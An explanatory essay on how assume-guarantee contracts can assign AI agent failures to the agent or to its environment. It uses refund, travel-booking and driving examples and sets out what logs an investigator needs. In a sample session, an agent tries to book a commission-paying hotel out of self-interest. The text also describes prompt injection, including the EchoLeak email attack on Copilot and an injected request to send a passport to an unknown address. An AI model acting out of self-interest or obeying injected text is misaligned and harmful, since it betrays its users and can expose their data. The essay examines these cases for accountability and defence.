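# Assume-guarantee contracts and the attribution of AI agent failures to the agent or its environment

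## How a contract divides fault between a component and its environment

An assume-guarantee contract specifies what one component of a system may assume about its environment, and what the component must guarantee when those assumptions hold. Computer scientists developed the idea in the early 1980s to reason about programs that run side by side, and engineers later adopted it for cars, aircraft and other products that many suppliers build together. Because the contract states the assumptions and guarantees separately, an investigator can check a failure against each and see whether the environment or the component fell short. Researchers now apply such contracts to AI agents, meaning language models together with the software that lets them act through tools over many steps.

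Dividing fault is a practical problem when several companies supply parts of one system. Suppose an online shop's agent refunds a customer $5,000 on a $50 order. One company trained the model. Another sells the harness, the software around the model that supplies its prompts, tools, permissions and memory. A third runs the payment tool, and a fourth runs the policy service that sets the agent's refund limit. The model company blames the harness for having no cap, the harness company blames the model for requesting the refund, the payment company points out that the request was well formed, and the policy company kept no log of its reply. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) describes a similar case, in which four companies supply the data, train the model, fine-tune it and deploy it, and finds that each company's share of a harm is difficult to prove. According to *Regulating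 autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), suppliers don't share what they know about risks, and a risk can arise from the interaction of their technologies, so nobody sees it until the system is in use. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) adds that responsibility is even harder to assign once agents trigger one another's behaviour.

A contract does not settle that whole argument. It settles whether a given part did what its specification required, given what it received.

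### The terms and the rule

The component is the part of the system that the investigator is judging. The environment is everything outside the component that interacts with it. When the component is the refund agent, the environment includes the customer, the payment tool, the policy service and any other agents. If the investigator judges the payment tool instead, the agent becomes part of the tool's environment.

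A contract pairs an assumption, which is what a component may rely on its environment to do, with a guarantee, which is what the component must do while the assumption holds. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, give a contract for a refund agent. Its assumption is that a policy service provides valid authorisation information, and its guarantee is that the agent issues refunds only within the authorised limit. They treat the customer's request as a trigger inside the guarantee, an event that creates an obligation during the run, rather than as part of the assumption. If the request were part of the assumption, a run in which nobody asked for a refund would count as a failure of the environment, and an agent that issued one anyway would not be held to its guarantee.

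The trace is the ordered record of what passed between a component and its environment in one run. For Xiao and colleagues, it is the sequence of the agent's tool calls, each paired with the tool's reply, because an agent's reasoning affects the outside world only through those calls. A good trace also records what made each change. Abadi and Lamport (1993), in *Composing Specifications*, explain why with a clock circuit that outputs increasing values and waits for an acknowledgement after each one. An "anti-clock" sends the acknowledgements and waits for the values. The two circuits display identical sequences of values even though they do opposite jobs. Abadi and Lamport therefore model a run as an alternating sequence of states and "agents", their word for anything that changes the state, with each agent responsible for the change into the next state.

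The formal rule needs three sets. Let M be all the behaviours the component can produce, A the behaviours in which the assumption holds, and G the behaviours in which the guarantee holds. The component is a correct implementation of its contract if

M ⊆ G ∪ not-A

A component is correct if every one of its behaviours either satisfies the guarantee or falls outside the assumption. An investigator usually has only a single trace, which can prove the component incorrect but cannot prove it correct, because the rule covers all behaviours. The rule also applies to each behaviour separately. Abadi and Lamport note that a specification of this kind can limit the average response time within one long run, but not the average over all possible runs. A supplier's promise that its agent fails in fewer than one run in a thousand is therefore not a guarantee in this sense, and no single trace can violate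 it.

An assumption limits when a system must behave correctly, and the system need not be able to enforce it. In Abadi and Lamport's example, a designer may assume that a user never presses two keys at once, even though the system cannot prevent it. Abadi and Lamport (1995) argue in *Conjoining Specifications* that some such limit is unavoidable because no component behaves as intended in a sufficiently hostile environment. For example, a circuit built for inputs of 0 and 1 may produce anything when a wire carries a voltage halfway between. *A Logical View of Composition* describes the system's obligations as void when the environment operates incorrectly.

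### Three verdicts

A small contract, adapted from one in Graebener, Incer and Murray's *A Compositional Approach to Diagnosing Faults in Cyber-Physical Systems*, shows how the rule works on a trace. The component receives a number i and returns a number o. The contract assumes 0 ≤ i ≤ 2 and guarantees o ≤ 2i + 1.

| Input i | Output o | Assumption | Guarantee | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | holds | holds (2 ≤ 3) | kept |
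| 1 | 5 | holds | fails (5 > 3) | broken |
| 3 | 9 | fails (3 > 2) | fails (9 > 7) | not in force |

In the last row the output exceeds the bound, but the contract required nothing of the component for an input of 3. The verdict would be the same if the component had returned 0. Graebener and colleagues label the three outcomes ACTIVE, FAIL and IDLE. Xiao and colleagues use the same labels for language-model agents but refine them for runs still in progress. An agent that has received a trigger and not yet responded is ACTIVE, because it can still meet the obligation by responding later. If the session ends without a response, the verdict becomes FAIL.

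A component that breaks its contract on the trace is faulty. A finding of "not in force" clears the component but doesn't identify what caused the harm. To identify the cause, the investigator must find the source of the bad input and judge that source by its own contract. Graebener and colleagues work through a system of three components. M1 must return a value a of at most 2, and M2 must return a value b of at most 3. M3 receives both, assumes that neither exceeds 5, and must return an output o no larger than either. Together they should keep o at 2 or below. The log shows a = 2, b = 7 and o = 3, so the system has failed.

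The investigator first suspects M3, which returned 3 when a was only 2. But b was 7, above the limit M3's contract assumes, so that contract did not apply. The investigator then checks M2, which produced b. M2's input was within range, so its output should have been at most 3, but it returned 7 and broke its contract. The investigator reaches this conclusion after checking six of the ten conditions in the three contracts.

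M2 is certainly faulty, but it may not have caused the wrong output. Receiving b = 7 does not force M3 to return 3 when a is 2, and M3 might have returned 3 even with a valid b. Graebener and colleagues acknowledge that, in general, when one faulty component violates another's assumption, they cannot tell whether the other also failed, because any behaviour satisfies a contract whose assumption has been violated.

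The search also depended on M2 having a contract. If a member of the public had typed in the 7, the investigator would have cleared M3 and found nobody to blame. The same could happen in the refund case. If the policy service returned a limit of $5,000 where the shop's rules allowed $50, the agent's contract did not apply, and the investigator can blame the service only if somebody wrote down what it was required to provide to the agent.

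### Where the idea comes from

The two halves of a contract come from preconditions and postconditions, which state what must be true before sequential code runs and what will be true after it finishes. In *Proofs of Networks of Processes*, Misra and Chandy (1981) extended this pairing to processes that run at the same time and communicate only through messages, specifying each process by two assertions. In 1983 Cliff Jones did the same for programs that share memory, where one program can change a variable while another is using it.

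Abadi and Lamport addressed the circularity that arises because each component is part of the others' environment. One component's guarantee serves as another's assumption, so a proof that the whole system works seems to presuppose its conclusion. Their 1993 paper established when this reasoning is sound. It used the plain form of the rule, "if the assumption holds, the guarantee holds", which a component can satisfy even after breaking its guarantee if the environment later violates the assumption. In a comment on their 1995 paper, Abadi and Lamport describe the repair, which requires the guarantee to remain true at least one step longer than the assumption. *Towards Explanation-based Distributed Goal Satisfaction* (Reinecke and Schupp, 2026) still credits assume-guarantee contracts to these two pairs of authors.

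Programmers came to the idea differently. From 1986, Bertrand Meyer promoted "design by contract", modelled on commercial dealings, along with the programming language Eiffel. Eiffel Software's *Building bug-free O-O software* illustrates it with an airline passenger who must reach the Santa Barbara airport at least five minutes before departure, bring only acceptable baggage and pay for the ticket. In return, the airline must take the passenger to Chicago, but it need not carry anyone who is late.

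In this tradition, a failed precondition is a bug in the calling code, and a failed postcondition is a bug in the code that was called. *Contracts for Higher-Order Functions* (Findler and Felleisen, 2002) extended this rule to languages in which one piece of code can pass another a function to use later. Suppose a routine g requires its caller to supply a function f that accepts numbers above 9 and returns numbers from 0 to 99. If g passes 0 to f, g is at fault. If g passes 10 to f and gets back −10, g's caller is at fault because it supplied f. Whoever supplied the bad value is blamed, however late the value appears. In *A complement to blame* (Wadler, 2015), every check carries one label for the code inside it and a complementary label for the surrounding context, so each failure is assigned to one of the two. A tool that a company connects to an AI agent is in much the same position as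 f. The agent is at fault for a malformed call, and whoever supplied the tool is at fault for a false reply.

Systems engineers wanted contracts for a more commercial reason. *A Generic Model of Contracts for Embedded Systems* (2007) starts from supply chains so dispersed that the companies in them must separate their responsibilities precisely. In *Contracts for System Design*, Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues (2018) unified the competing versions in one general theory, which defines a contract by the set of its correct implementations and the set of its legal environments. They propose contracts as a technical counterpart to the legal agreements between a manufacturer and its suppliers. They also report that failures requiring rework across companies recur because specifications describe the conditions of use incompletely, so the neglected half of a contract is usually the assumption.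 Software for policing AI agents has a similar gap. Xiao and colleagues compare their system with FORGE and Agent-C, which also check an agent's actions against logical rules, and find that neither separates what the environment must supply from what the agent must do.

Programmers and engineers assign blame in similar ways, but a failed assumption means different things in the two fields. In programming, the contract is between two programs, a caller and the code it calls. The caller has a duty to meet the precondition, so it is at fault when the precondition fails. Eiffel Software applies contracts only between two software modules, not between a module and a human or an external device, and says programmers should handle bad user input with ordinary checks. Much of an AI agent's environment falls outside that limit. No one has a duty to make customers, web pages or incoming emails meet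 the agent's assumptions, so no one is at fault when they don't.

### Four questions inside the word "blame"

Even a sound verdict gives people only part of what they want to know after a failure. "Blame" can refer to who deviated from a specification, what caused the harm, who is answerable for it, or who must pay. People do not ordinarily keep these questions fully separate. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) asked participants separately about causality, blame, foreseeability and what would have happened otherwise, and they rated the AI higher on all four.

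A contract verdict identifies a deviation, which may not be the cause of a failure. A component can break its contract with no effect on the system, and two faults can cancel each other out. The event that starts a failure may also break no contract, as in a simplified scenario that Graebener and colleagues based loosely on tests of Alice, Caltech's driverless car in the 2007 DARPA Urban Challenge. Alice brakes for cars already waiting at an intersection. The braking tips its laser sensors towards the ground, and it briefly loses sight of the other cars. When it has stopped and sees them again, it treats them as new arrivals and drives out ahead of them. The perception contract assumed only that visibility was not poor, and it guaranteed correct detection of the cars. The diagnosis, which required checking 50 of 656 component-level statements, therefore traces the failure to perception. Yet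 braking started the sequence, and none of the contracts governing the right of way mentioned the angle of the sensors. If the perception contract had assumed level sensors, perception would not have broken it in the same trace. Graebener and colleagues acknowledge that a broken contract can mean either that the component failed or that its contract described the operating conditions badly.

Only people and organisations can be answerable for a failure, so a fault traced to a component must then be traced to whoever is responsible for that component. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) describes this as breaking a harm down into the causal contributions of components and then mapping those contributions to the parties that bear them. The mapping is seldom one to one. For example, the harness company may have written the refund agent's instructions while the shop,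 as deployer (the organisation that puts the agent to use), chose its permissions. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes allocating responsibility by each actor's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent the harm. A trace is good evidence of contribution but contains little about what a supplier knew. Sometimes every component meets its contract and the system still fails, because the guarantees together did not cover everything the system was supposed to do. Responsibility then falls to the integrator, which combines the components into one system and is answerable for whether they work together.

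Who pays for a failure can be decided separately from who is at fault. An insurer pays for damage it had no part in, and a legal agreement between suppliers can place the cost on a company whose software worked as specified. Some schemes pay without even establishing what caused the harm. The vaccine-injury fund that *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* cites as a model for AI harms pays roughly 60% of its awards through settlements in which the government never finds that the vaccine caused the injury.

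## Drawing the boundary and writing the agent's contract

Whether a mistake counts against the component or its environment can depend on where the investigator draws the line between them. For an AI agent, there are at least three options for the component: the model alone, the model with its harness, or the deployer's whole product, which also includes the tools and data that the deployer runs.

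### What counts as the component

Suppose a travel agency offers an agent that books hotels. A traveller asks for a refundable room in Lisbon for under €200 a night. The agent books a room at €180, the traveller's plans change, and the hotel refuses a refund. Any of three faults could be the cause. The harness may have shortened a long conversation before passing it to the model and lost the word "refundable". The agency's own listings tool may have described the room wrongly. Or the hotel may have sent the agency the wrong terms.

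The contract has the same form at every boundary. The component may assume that the information it receives is complete and correct, and it must book only rooms that meet the traveller's conditions.

| What went wrong | Model alone | Model and harness | Whole product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The harness lost the word "refundable" | not in force | broken | broken |
| The agency's listings tool gave the wrong terms | not in force | not in force | broken |
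| The hotel sent the agency the wrong terms | not in force | not in force | not in force |

The events are the same in every column. Each time the boundary moves outwards, part of the environment becomes part of the component, so a failed assumption about that part becomes a failed guarantee.

The right column depends on the purpose. The traveller dealt only with the agency and so cares about the last. The agency needs the other two to work out which supplier to pursue. An investigator can use all three, starting with the widest boundary and working inwards. If the product broke its contract but the contract for the model and harness was not in force, the fault lies between those two boundaries, which here means in the listings tool.

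Working inwards is reliable only if the contracts fit together, so that the product keeps its contract whenever every part keeps its own. To check this, the integrator matches each assumption in a part's contract to another part's guarantee or to an assumption in the whole product's contract. These dependencies must not be circular. Suppose the model's contract assumes that the harness passes on every condition the traveller has stated, but the harness's contract guarantees only that it passes on the latest 50 messages. The product can then fail even though both parts keep their contracts, and the integrator is responsible for the gap.

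The parties should agree on the boundary before any failure, because a company that picks it afterward can pick one that clears it of blame. They should also be wary of a very narrow boundary. Graydon and Bate's *The Nature and Content of Safety Contracts* discusses software that estimates the fuel level in a heavy road vehicle. The software cannot hurt anyone by itself, but a driver misled by a wrong estimate may run out of fuel, and some large vehicles become uncontrollable when the engine loses power. A contract that covers only the estimator's inputs and outputs omits that danger.

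### From a list of events to a contract

From here on, the component is the agent, meaning the model with its harness. The drafter begins by listing everything that crosses the boundary and marking which side controls each item.

| Event | Controlled by |
|---|---|
| The traveller states or changes a condition | environment |
| The agent requests a search | agent |
| The listings tool replies, or fails to reply | environment |
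| The agent requests a booking, with a maximum price | agent |
| The booking tool charges the card and confirms | environment |
| The agent reports the result to the traveller | agent |

"Room booked" would be a poor entry because it depends on both the agent and the hotel. Splitting it into a request and a confirmation makes the agent responsible for the first and the hotel for the second.

Assumptions should restrict only events that the environment controls. If the contract assumed at most one booking request per night, an agent that made two requests for the same night would make the assumption false by its own conduct, and the verdict would be "not in force". That limit belongs in the guarantee. "The model has understood the request" is also unsuitable as an assumption, since nothing in the environment can make it true. The guarantee may include the environment's events as conditions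 but not as promised outcomes. For example, the agent can promise to request a booking only after a suitable listing arrives, but not that the hotel will honour the booking.

A reasonable draft contract for the travel agent assumes that listings match the hotels' actual terms and that the booking tool never charges more than the maximum in the request. It guarantees that every room the agent books meets the traveller's conditions, that the agent books one room per night, and that it tells the traveller if nothing qualifies.

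This guarantee concerns the hotel's real terms, which the agent never sees. A contract can guarantee something the component can't observe, and this is often useful. Consider a fuel gauge that receives only a voltage v, between 0 and 5 volts, from a sensor in the tank. The driver wants the displayed level l to equal the real level f. The contract therefore assumes that f = v/5, which links what the gauge can observe to what the driver cares about, and guarantees that l = f. A gauge that displays v/5 satisfies this contract.

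Often one company builds the component and another builds everything around it, and the two share only the contract. Each company then has two conditions to meet. As before, let M be the component, A the assumption and G the guarantee. Let E be the behaviours the environment permits.

- The supplier ensures that A ∩ M ⊆ G and A ∩ G ⊆ M.
- The customer ensures that E ⊆ A and E ∩ G ≠ ∅.

The condition A ∩ M ⊆ G is equivalent to the correctness rule M ⊆ G ∪ not-A. If the environment also satisfies the assumption (E ⊆ A), every behaviour of the assembled system satisfies the guarantee. But this would be true even if the component and the environment could not run together, because a system with no behaviours has none that violate the guarantee. The other two conditions rule out that case. Since E ∩ G is not empty, the environment permits at least one behaviour that satisfies the guarantee. That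 behaviour is in both A and G, so the component must permit it too, and the assembled system can run.

The condition A ∩ G ⊆ M is demanding because it requires the component to permit everything the contract allows. It suits physical parts, where neither side controls a shared quantity such as a voltage. Messages and tool calls have a sender and a receiver, so it is typically enough for each side to accept whatever the other may send. A travel agent can then prefer some qualifying hotels over others.

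The last drafting step is to check that the contract is possible to satisfy. A suitable environment can exist only if A and G overlap. They don't if, for example, the contract assumes that the booking tool confirms only after payment, and guarantees that the agent pays only after confirmation and that every session ends with a paid booking. For a suitable component to exist, the test is

A ∩ view(A ∩ G) ⊆ G

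where view(S) contains every behaviour that looks, from the component's side, the same as some behaviour in S. In other words, the component must be able to tell from what it sees whether it is meeting the guarantee.

The travel contract fails this test without the assumption that listings are accurate. Two hotels could then send identical listings even though only one gives refunds, and an agent that books based on such a listing will sometimes break its guarantee. An agent that never books would never break the guarantee, but the condition A ∩ G ⊆ M rules it out because the contract allows bookings at refundable hotels. The drafter must either restore the assumption or limit the guarantee to what the listing states.

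### Agents sold to many customers

These checks require someone to know the environment. Companies that sell models and harnesses mostly don't, because they write for customers they have never met. Graydon and Bate studied the same problem in safety-critical software that manufacturers reuse from one vehicle to the next. They distinguish a component type, the reusable product, from a component instance, which is that product installed in a particular system. They conclude that contracts for types "are guesses about what might be required".

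The list of assumptions is the weakest part of the contract. Nobody can prove that a formal model includes everything important about the world, and developers cannot reliably list everything their software relies on. Graydon and Bate cite the inquiry into the 1996 loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket to show that unrecorded assumptions can lead to an accident. They criticise theories that treat the stated assumptions as complete, and they want engineers to search for unstated ones in each system where they install a component. A trace on which every written assumption held is therefore weaker evidence against the component than it looks, because an unwritten one may have failed.

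Test evidence also transfers poorly to other setups. One of Graydon and Bate's sample contracts guarantees that a task will finish within 1 millisecond. It assumes a named compiler with optimisation switched off, a named processor running at 200 megahertz with its caches disabled, and no interruptions. Graydon and Bate still mark the guarantee "informative only", because a change of compiler or processor means measuring again. They propose adding two fields to every contract, one for how much confidence the evidence supports and one for whether the contract is settled or still a design target.

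This problem is more severe for AI agents. A new model version, a reworded system prompt or an added tool can change an agent's behaviour as much as a new compiler changes a program's timing, so a supplier's test results hold only for the combination of model, prompt and tools it tested. An agent's contract should include that combination in its assumptions.

### Who decides what the agent may assume

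Whoever writes the assumptions largely decides the verdicts. A supplier can avoid blame by assuming a perfect environment, in which every request is unambiguous, every listing is true and no web page contains hostile text. Real runs almost never satisfy such an assumption, so the verdict is almost always "not in force". A powerful customer can refuse to allow any assumptions, which makes the agent responsible even when it fails because a hotel's listing is false.

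Both extreme contracts fail the drafting conditions. If the contract assumes a perfect environment, the customer cannot honestly promise that E ⊆ A. If it assumes nothing about the environment, no useful component passes the existence test. Many contracts between these extremes can be satisfied, and the parties cannot choose among them by logic alone. They have to decide which risks each side should reasonably bear.

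Makers of self-driving cars faced this choice before makers of AI agents did. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway cannot guarantee that the cars around it won't hit it. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) also states that no car can ensure absolute safety by its own behaviour. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) therefore aim instead for a car that never causes an accident. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), from the driving-technology company Mobileye, is a mathematical interpretation of the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others.

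### How Responsibility-Sensitive Safety assigns blame

RSS formalises five rules. A vehicle must not hit someone from behind, cut in recklessly, or take right of way that others have not given. It must be careful where visibility is limited, and it must avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another.

For one car following another, the model defines a safe gap:

d = v_r ρ + ½ aρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / 2b_min − v_f² / 2b_max

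Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear driver's response time. The rear car may accelerate at no more than a during the response time and must then brake at b_min or harder. The first three terms add up to the distance it covers before stopping. The last term is the front car's stopping distance if it brakes at b_max, the hardest braking the rear driver has to expect. A negative result counts as zero. When the gap is smaller than d, the situation is dangerous and each car has a "proper response". The rear car must brake as described, and the front car must not brake harder than b_max. A car that fails to respond properly is responsible for the accident.

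So b_max is an assumption about the environment, and changing it changes who is to blame. Suppose two cars are travelling at 30 m/s, 60 metres apart, with a response time of 1 second, a = 2 m/s² and b_min = 5 m/s². The front car brakes at 8 m/s². If the rear car then does only the minimum the model requires, it needs a gap of 77 metres to stop in time, so the cars collide.

| Hardest braking to expect (b_max) | Safe gap | Responsible for the collision |
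|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 58 m | front car, which braked harder than allowed |
| 10 m/s² | 88 m | rear car, which was already too close |
| no limit | 133 m | rear car, which was already too close |

If there is no limit on how hard the car ahead is assumed to brake, every driver must treat it as stationary, and traffic cannot flow normally. If the limit is low, drivers may leave short gaps and are not blamed for some of the collisions that result. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set these limits, because they determine what every driver is entitled to assume about everyone else.

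The model also handles cases in which the car behind is not at fault. Two cars can collide only when they are too close both lengthwise and sideways, so under RSS the required response depends on which distance became unsafe last. When one car follows another in the same lane, that is the lengthwise gap, and the rear car must brake. When a car swerves in from the next lane, it is the sideways gap, and the swerving car must stop moving across. If it keeps moving across and the other car hits it from behind as a result, the swerving car is responsible.

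Unlike an ordinary assume-guarantee contract, RSS still imposes duties after an assumption fails. Under its fifth rule, a driver whose neighbour behaves improperly must take evasive action if a safe manoeuvre exists. Likewise, a driver with a green light must brake for a car stuck in the junction if there is room to stop. In effect, RSS adds a second contract, with a weaker assumption and a more modest guarantee, that applies when the first one's assumption fails. AI agents need something similar. An AI travel agent that receives a listing for a €1 suite at a luxury hotel may have no duty to discover the true price, but its contract can still require it to stop and ask.

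RSS leaves some accidents without a clear culprit. In one example, a car follows another at a safe distance. The leading car swerves at the last moment to avoid a stationary vehicle, and the follower, with no room to swerve, hits that vehicle. The follower was entitled to assume that the leader would keep a safe distance from whatever was ahead. The leader did not, but it was not in the collision, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say it is unclear whether the leader can be blamed. They prove that no collisions occur if everyone follows the rules, so somebody must have broken one, but that person may not have been involved in the crash.

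### Criticism of the driving model, and a standard for assumptions

Support for RSS comes mainly from proofs. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) expressed RSS in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that mix software decisions with continuous motion, and proved the absence of lengthwise collisions. It also compiled the model into code for simulation, so that a counterexample found in a test can be carried back to the formal model. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) objects that RSS states its rules through equations of motion without putting them into a formal logic, so nobody can derive what the rules jointly imply. It adds that the line RSS draws between assertive and aggressive driving depends on what a particular society accepts.

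A further worry is that Mobileye, which drew that line, is a technology supplier that could itself be held liable. According to Xconomy's *Mobileye Sets Safety-Based Rules of the Road for Self-Driving Tech* (2018), Shashua argued that a formal notion of blame is necessary because liability will fall on technology suppliers and car makers. In an article on the website of AFHU, RSS's makers say that a vehicle programmed to follow an agreed standard of blame could not cause an accident attributable to its own system. For planning, this is nearly true by definition, because the standard defines fault as departure from the rules the vehicle follows. It shows that the car is blameless under the standard, but not how many people get hurt. Mobileye's *paving the way toward safer roads for all* accepts that human judgement includes avoiding accidents "and not merely avoiding blame", and the fifth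 rule is meant to address this.

One remedy is to use shared assumptions instead of letting each company set its own. IEEE 2846, a standard published in 2022, lists the minimum assumptions about the reasonably foreseeable behaviour of other road users for developers to consider in their safety models. "Reasonably foreseeable" is a useful test for agents too, and it resembles the legal idea of foreseeable misuse. A similar list for booking agents might allow the assumption that a payment tool respects the maximum in a request, but it should not allow the assumption that emails and web pages are free of prompt injection, which is text placed in data the agent reads that the agent treats as an instruction. Such attacks are well known, so a supplier that assumes they won't happen is assuming a perfect environment.

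The comparison with driving is limited. RSS works because a few physical quantities describe most of what a nearby car can do. But much of an agent's environment is language, and no parameter like b_max limits how misleading an email can be.

### What serves as a contract today

Without a written contract, an investigator has to assemble one from documents that companies wrote for other purposes. A usage policy, the model company's rules for its customers, mostly restricts the environment. Its terms are often broad, so deciding whether a customer broke them takes judgement. A system card reports the developer's tests of a model and the model's known weaknesses. Its findings are often rates over many runs, so no single trace can violate them, but they help show what a deployer could have known.

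Tool documentation comes closest to a contract, since it specifies what a call must contain and what form the reply will take. A program can check both against a trace, but it usually cannot check whether a well-formed reply was true. Operating procedures, the deployer's own instructions for the task, vary most in how easily they can be checked. "Never spend more than €200 a night" is easy to check, but "Choose somewhere suitable for a family" is not, unless the parties have agreed in advance who decides what is suitable.

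These documents also do not prevent breaches. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) observe that instructions, policies and agreements are all text, which cannot make an agent comply. They propose a formal contract that a separate program enforces at every tool call.

### Contracts that name who answers for each assumption

In their example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. Three constraints must hold at every moment: spending commitments, including fees, stay within €2,000; the passport goes only to the designated consulate; and every hotel has a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10. Rating a hotel requires judgement, so the parties appoint an "expert", a particular model with a particular prompt, and agree to treat its verdict as the truth.

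The agent runs inside a program called the Airlock, which is its only channel to the outside world. With each tool call, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the call satisfies the constraints. The proof must cover every state the agent cannot rule out from what it sees and every outcome the tool's description allows. The Airlock checks the proof and runs the call only if the proof is valid.

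In a sample session, the agent first tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no rating, so no valid proof exists and the Airlock rejects the call. The agent asks for a rating and gets a 5. It asks again and gets the same 5, because the first answer is on record. It then finds a hotel rated 8 and books it for €900. Later the agent receives an email with instructions to send the passport to an unknown address, and the Airlock rejects that call too. The Airlock can reject both calls without detecting the agent's self-interest or the prompt injection.

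This design moves the boundary again. The component that carries the guarantee is now the Airlock, and the agent has become part of the environment, a part about which the contract assumes nothing. The family gets what a customer with no assumptions wanted, at least with respect to the agent's conduct. Assumptions about everything else remain, and Ciliberto and colleagues list seven:

- the proof checker accepts only true statements;
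- the tools' descriptions cover everything the tools can do;
- the Airlock's control routine starts the contract in a compliant state and keeps it compliant between calls;
- a call runs only with an accepted proof, while that proof is still current;
- the Airlock's records continue to match the world;
- a world that matches compliant records is one the parties would regard as safe;
- the agent cannot act around the Airlock.

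If all seven assumptions hold, the protection holds in the world from the moment the contract starts until it closes, whatever the agent does. So if the agency's agent leaks the passport during that time, at least one of the assumptions was false. The framework assigns each assumption to whoever answers for it, so the investigator has a list of possible causes and knows who answers for each. For example, the developer of a payment module can prove that the module records every payment instruction before sending it, under stated conditions about who else can alter the record or use the payment credentials. The family and the agency agree, when they sign, that the constraints and the chosen expert express the protection they want.

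After a verdict of "not in force", the investigator knows whom to examine next. That party's evidence may still be poor, however, and much of the difficulty shifts to checking the tool descriptions. Somebody has to establish that a booking service's real behaviour stays within its description, including price changes and cancellations during a call. The guarantee also covers only harm that the constraints rule out, so it does not ensure that the agent ever finishes the trip. Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge that enforcement cannot repair an agreement with the wrong terms. The family's contract does not require hotel bookings to be refundable, so the agent could prove that a non-refundable booking complies, and the Airlock would let it through.

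## What must be recorded, and how well fault can be read from the record

A contract determines what the parties must record. An investigator can check a clause only if the trace includes every event the clause mentions, when it happened, and who or what caused it. The travel agent's contract calls for these records:

| Clause | What the record must contain | Who can record it |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption: listings match the hotels' actual terms | each listing as the agent received it, and the hotel's terms at that moment | agency, hotel |
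| Assumption: the booking tool never charges more than the maximum | the maximum in each request, and the amount charged | agency, payment company |
| Guarantee: every room booked meets the traveller's conditions | everything the traveller wrote, every booking request, and the hotel's terms | agency, hotel |
| Guarantee: one room per night | every booking request, including failed and repeated ones | agency |
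| Guarantee: the agent tells the traveller if nothing qualifies | every search result, every message to the traveller, and the end of the session | agency |

The verdict can depend on the order of events. Suppose a hotel stops offering refunds at about the moment the agent books. If the change came first, the listing was already wrong and the assumption failed; otherwise it held. The hotel's clock and the agency's may differ by more than the time between the two events, so it is safer for the hotel to number each version of its terms and include the number in every reply.

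The record must also show who took each action, since a cancelled booking looks the same whoever cancelled it. It must be complete, because an agent breaks the last guarantee by sending nothing, and the investigator has to know that no message is missing from the log. Numbering the entries consecutively helps, since a deleted entry leaves a gap.

The contract should name the tested combination of model, prompt and tools, so the log must include the version of each, and of the harness. It must also include the permissions the agent held at each step, any messages from other agents with the sender's identity, and both what the harness received and what the harness passed to the model. Without a record of what was passed to the model, nobody can tell whether the harness lost the word "refundable" or the model failed to act on it.

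Developers often keep logs of only what the agents produced. Chen, Wang and colleagues (*Seeing the Whole Elephant*, 2026) examined 184 failed runs with such logs and concluded that in at least 21% of them, a developer could not reliably work out who was at fault.

### What incident investigators ask for

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, arrive at a similar list by asking what causes incidents. They borrow methods from the study of human error in fields such as aviation, and sort causes into three groups:

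- **System factors** stay the same from one use to the next. They include training data, learning methods, the system prompt and the harness code.
- **Contextual factors** belong to the particular run. They include how the user defined the task, which tools the agent had, and what information it could reach.
- **Cognitive errors** are flaws in what the agent then did, such as overlooking an input, misunderstanding it, choosing badly or carrying out a choice incorrectly. The term describes behaviour and does not imply a human-like mind.

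Ezell and colleagues ask for three kinds of record to identify these causes. Activity logs should cover the inputs and outputs of every component, including the model's written reasoning, although that reasoning does not always match how the model reached its answer. System documentation should include a log of changes and, for severe incidents, enough access to run the system again. Tool records should include the tool's version, its errors and its state before, during and after the agent used it. Because much of this information is private, they would put only the non-sensitive parts in an incident report and have companies keep the rest for investigators.

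Ezell and colleagues apply the framework to EchoLeak, a 2025 vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. All three groups of causes are present. Copilot's filters missed the instructions, an attacker placed them in the inbox, and the agent either mistook them for a user's request or recognised that they were not one and complied anyway. Ezell and colleagues could not be more precise because the public advisories left out the logs.

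This is a good way to find things to fix, but it does not assign fault. Ezell and colleagues acknowledge that the line between system and contextual factors can blur. An agent's reward function, for example, is part of the system but encodes a goal that comes from the task. They advise analysts to use whichever category best helps them find a remedy. A contract needs a fixed boundary, because moving a cause across it changes which side is at fault. Excessive permissions are a contextual factor in their scheme, but a contract assigns them to the component if the component includes the harness.

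### When nobody can observe an assumption

A missing record of the environment matters only when the guarantee failed. In that case, if nobody can establish whether the assumption held, the investigator cannot tell whether the contract was broken or was not in force.

Suppose the hotel refuses a refund and nobody saved its terms from the day of the booking. Its current web page is weak evidence of those terms because they may have changed since. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, describe the same difficulty in labelling failed runs. The people labelling the logs had to visit a website themselves to learn whether it lacked some information or the agent had failed to find it.

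Sometimes another record can serve as a substitute, such as a confirmation email that states the cancellation terms. Otherwise the investigator should leave the verdict open. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) has a "contested" label for this, which applies, for example, when two source systems have conflicting records of whether a shipment took place.

Someone still bears the loss when the verdict is open. The parties can prepare for this by naming, in the contract, who must keep each record and what verdict follows if it is missing. A missing record should count against whoever agreed to keep it, much as a court may presume against a party that fails to produce evidence. If a missing record always meant "not in force", the agent's supplier would benefit from recording as little as possible about the environment.

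### When the suspect holds the only log

The company that runs the harness often has the only full record of what the model received, and it may also be the one suspected of causing the failure. Ezell and colleagues note that developers have little incentive to share some of their findings.

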